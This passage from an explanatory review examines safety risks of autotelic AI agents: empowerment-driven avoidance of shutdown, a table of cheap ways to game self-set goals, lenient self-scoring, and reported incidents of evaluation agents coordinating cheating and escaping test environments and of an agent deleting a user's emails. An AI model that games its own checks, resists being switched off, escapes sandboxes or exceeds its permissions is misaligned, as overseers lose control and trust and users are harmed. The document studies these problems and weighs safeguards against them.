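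A drive written in words could tell the two goals apart, but a goal can be "novel and interesting" and still be harmful. Whether it is harmful may also depend on circumstances that its description leaves out. Molinaro and colleagues mention Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Tessa was not an autotelic agent, but the case shows how a goal that is reasonable for many people can be dangerous for others.

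The designer could build a penalty for harm into the drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a perfectly specified safety goal should minimise the danger, but points out that specifying goals correctly is an unsolved problem. It is especially hard for an autotelic agent, because the designer has to define harm for goals that nobody has thought of yet.

### Competence and control

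An agent with a drive for competence can succeed more often by improving its skills or by making its surroundings easier to control. For instance, if a child keeps taking a robot's blocks, the robot will build more towers once it learns to shut the child out of the room.

Researchers measure control over the surroundings as empowerment. Let G be the agent's goal and S the state it reaches. The mutual information between them is

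I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(G) is an observer's uncertainty about the goal before the attempt, and H(G | S) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the result. Empowerment is the maximum of I(G; S) over all ways of choosing goals. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, which uses actions instead of goals.

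Suppose a robot pushes a box to one of four corners, choosing each equally often, so that H(G) is 2 bits.

| Situation | H(G \| S) | I(G; S) |
|---|---|---|
| The box always reaches the chosen corner | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A barrier blocks the two far corners, so the box stops at the near corner on the same side | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Someone has switched the robot off, so the box never moves | 2 bits | 0 bits |

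A robot that sought empowerment would therefore have a reason to remove the barrier and avoid being switched off, although nobody had given it the goal of surviving. It would not simply cause chaos, because I(G; S) also equals H(S) − H(S | G), the variety of the results minus their unpredictability given the goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as a combination of controllability and variety.

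Training with this formula does not always make an agent seek power. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which depends only on the situation, from effective empowerment, which also depends on how the agent acts. Many methods teach an agent skills that lead to clearly different outcomes, which raises its effective empowerment but does not make it look for situations that offer more control. A robot trained this way would learn to use the corners it can reach and might never touch the barrier.

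Other competence drives probably differ in how strongly they favour control. An agent that seeks high average success always benefits from preventing interference. One that seeks learning progress benefits from this only while its success rate is changing, but it has a lasting reason to gain access to new things to learn.

Control is also useful to agents that don't value it for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe in this way. If so, a variety of goals offers little protection, because an agent has to stay switched on whether it wants to build towers or draw butterflies. The risk should be greater for agents that plan over days than for a robot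 arm whose attempts last five seconds.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent may seek power because of its drive, not only as a means to reward. They study Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to approximate AIXI, an ideal reward-maximiser that no real computer could run. Under certain conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi show that one term in Self-AIXI's objective also appears in a formula for estimating empowerment, and conclude that the agent maximises empowerment as it learns.

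This conclusion goes further than the mathematics supports. The term measures the gap between the agent's policy and the ideal one. As the gap closes, the estimate of empowerment becomes more accurate, but the agent doesn't necessarily move to situations where its empowerment is higher. The paper also includes no experiments.

There is some evidence of instrumental convergence. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined an incident in which over 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. But these agents were given their tasks and had no built-in drive for competence.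 It is still a conjecture that such a drive would lead an advanced agent to seek power over people.

Measuring empowerment could help test it, but is difficult. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) notes that some earlier methods measure only the control the agent achieves with its current policy, which may be far below what is possible. A low score may just mean that the agent hasn't yet learned to use the control available to it.

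### Satisfying the drive cheaply

An agent that writes its own goals and scores its own attempts can satisfy most drives without learning anything useful.

| Drive | A cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Success at its own goals | Choose outcomes that are already true |
| Intermediate difficulty | Write a test that passes at random half the time |
| Learning progress | Start with a strict test and gradually loosen it |
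| Interestingness, as judged by a language model | Describe ordinary goals in striking words |

These can all happen without any intention to cheat, because a goal generator trained on the drive's score learns to produce whatever kinds of goals score well. This is why the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues began producing convoluted "A or B or C" statements. Voyager is less prone to this because its goal generator, GPT-4, is not trained on the results.

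The scoring can also go wrong when people set the goals. *RLSR* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using the model's judgments of its own answers as rewards. With weaker judging instructions, these rewards drifted from those a fixed checking program would have given, and the model did poorly when evaluated. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions repeatedly to stop the model from marking wrong answers as correct.

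Long-running agents can make the same mistake without any training. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent revise its work repeatedly and used simulated users to measure the effect. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent used its own judgment to choose which changes to keep, it kept all of them, and later changes undid 19% of the best result it had reached.

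This pilot study tested a single agent, and the researchers set its objective. Still, an autotelic agent that judged itself this leniently would record learning progress where there was none. The island agent cancelled its own juggling record, so self-scoring does not always fail this way, but nobody has measured how often such agents catch their own mistakes.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

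In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define an open-ended system as one whose output stays both novel and learnable for an observer. Output is novel if there are always later results the observer finds harder to predict, and learnable if studying past results makes future ones easier to predict. They argue that a superhuman AI must be open-ended because it has to discover things no human knows, and that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to be enough.

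Hughes and colleagues regard safety as part of the same project. By their definition, a system is open-ended for people only if they can learn from what it produces, so it stops being open-ended for them once they can no longer understand its output. This gives designers a reason to keep people informed, but it doesn't make the output safe, since people can also learn from dangerous things, as biologists could from a series of new pathogens.

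Sheth and colleagues use almost the same definition to argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to make safe. If later results are always harder to foresee, a safety check today is weak evidence of what the system will produce next year. But unpredictable output is not always dangerous. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes moves experts don't expect, but it can only place stones on a board.

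They also argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. One product growing faster than its security does not show that every design must make the same trade-off. Their more moderate practical advice is to allow freer exploration in art and games, and slower, more constrained exploration in fields such as drug discovery.

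Most autotelic agents have a fixed drive, so Sheth and colleagues' claim that open-ended systems have no fixed objective does not apply to them. Ecoffet and colleagues raise a problem that applies even when the drive is fixed. They think that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because people can question the desires that evolution gave them. An agent that could never question its drive would remain bound to any flaw in it, but if the agent could outgrow its drive, giving it a fixed one would not guarantee much.

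It is unclear whether designers can steer autotelic agents. The history of breeding and ecology offers evidence for both answers. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads people released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

*Is this machine playing?* recommends letting agents explore freely only in places built for play and having them follow instructions strictly elsewhere, much as adults expect of children. It warns that an agent used to directing itself may follow instructions less reliably and be harder to oversee. The island has no connection to the internet, and the software records everything for later review.

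Designers can also seek open-ended results from a system whose goals people set. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended although people chose its only goal, winning. FunSearch evolves programs that contain new mathematical discoveries, but people choose the problem and how to score solutions. Designers then know the goal, even if they can't predict how the system will pursue it.

This approach needs a goal that people can state and score in advance, and it can take a lot of computation. FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a new rule for packing items into bins. The approach also does not remove the risk from instrumental goals, as the agents in the OpenAI evaluation showed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further, proposing a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent.

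### Safeguards for different parts of the agent

The main safeguards act on different parts of an autotelic agent, and each leaves some problems unsolved.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the goal space | Goals of a forbidden kind | Harmful ways of reaching permitted goals |
| Screening proposed goals | Goals that are recognisably harmful or useless | Goals whose harm depends on missing context |
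| Independent success tests | False successes and lenient scoring | Harmful goals that the agent really achieves |
| Practice in simulation | Damage during practice | Escape, and harmful use of skills afterwards |

Limiting the goal space works well if the designer can list every goal in it. It is less reliable when goals are sentences, because an agent can combine permitted words into goals that nobody listed, as IMAGINE did when it set out to grow plants. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes limits based on consequences instead. An agent could adopt a new goal by itself only if the goal stayed within the agent's mission, needed no new permissions, had a measurable result and a limited budget, and was reversible. Anything that changed the agent's mission or its effect on the outside world would need the owner's approval. The agent would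 still have to judge correctly what is reversible.

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, but it is hard to find the limit of safe behaviour without crossing it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for this problem, in which a system must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

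Screening filters goals after the generator proposes them. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one language model acts as proposer, solver and judge, and a question enters the training pool only if the judge approves it. Pu and colleagues found that a filter can determine whether training succeeds or collapses. But these filters check whether problems are clear, solvable or consistent, so they provide no direct evidence that screening would catch harmful goals. A judge that shares the proposer's weights may also miss the same flaws the proposer misses.

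The evidence is strongest for independent success tests. In *CompassPlay* (2026) and *More* (2026), as in Absolute Zero, a program scores each attempt, so neither the proposer nor the solver can loosen the standard. This works only for problems whose answers a program can check.

Without such a program, a second language model can help. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) used language models to simulate games such as guessing a city, and the agent sometimes got the simulator to declare a success it had not earned. The researchers added a separate judge to filter these out, but still found 3 false successes when they checked 200 of the remaining ones by hand. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested whether judges would favour answers for their length, formatting or tone, and found that detailed scoring criteria made every model harder to fool.

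Even a better judge may misjudge changes if it has access only to what the agent has written. Park and Choi gave a strong judge the agent's complete work, the latest changes and the judge's own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the measured result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a task where success could be checked from the work itself, the same judge accepted no false improvements. An evaluator with access to the simulated users' results did better than the agent's own verdict, even when it reported only pass or fail for each change. Tests of goals about the outside world should therefore measure results there instead of relying on the agent's report.

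Simulation limits the damage an agent can do while it practises. Bolouri and colleagues ran their experiments only in simulation and kept records of the code and its behaviour. But designers may not know everything their simulation allows. The mid-jump throw that surprised the island's researchers was harmless, but a similar oversight could let an agent escape a less secure sandbox. Agents have already broken out of the OpenAI evaluation.

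Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures when agents move from simulation to reality, because no simulation is completely accurate. They suggest first moving agents from a rough simulation to a more detailed one, which is cheaper and safer than testing them on physical robots.

For real-world use, Bolouri and colleagues call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its actions. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw incident that shows why these safeguards should not depend on the agent's memory. An agent was told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when its software compressed a long conversation. It continued its task and began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.
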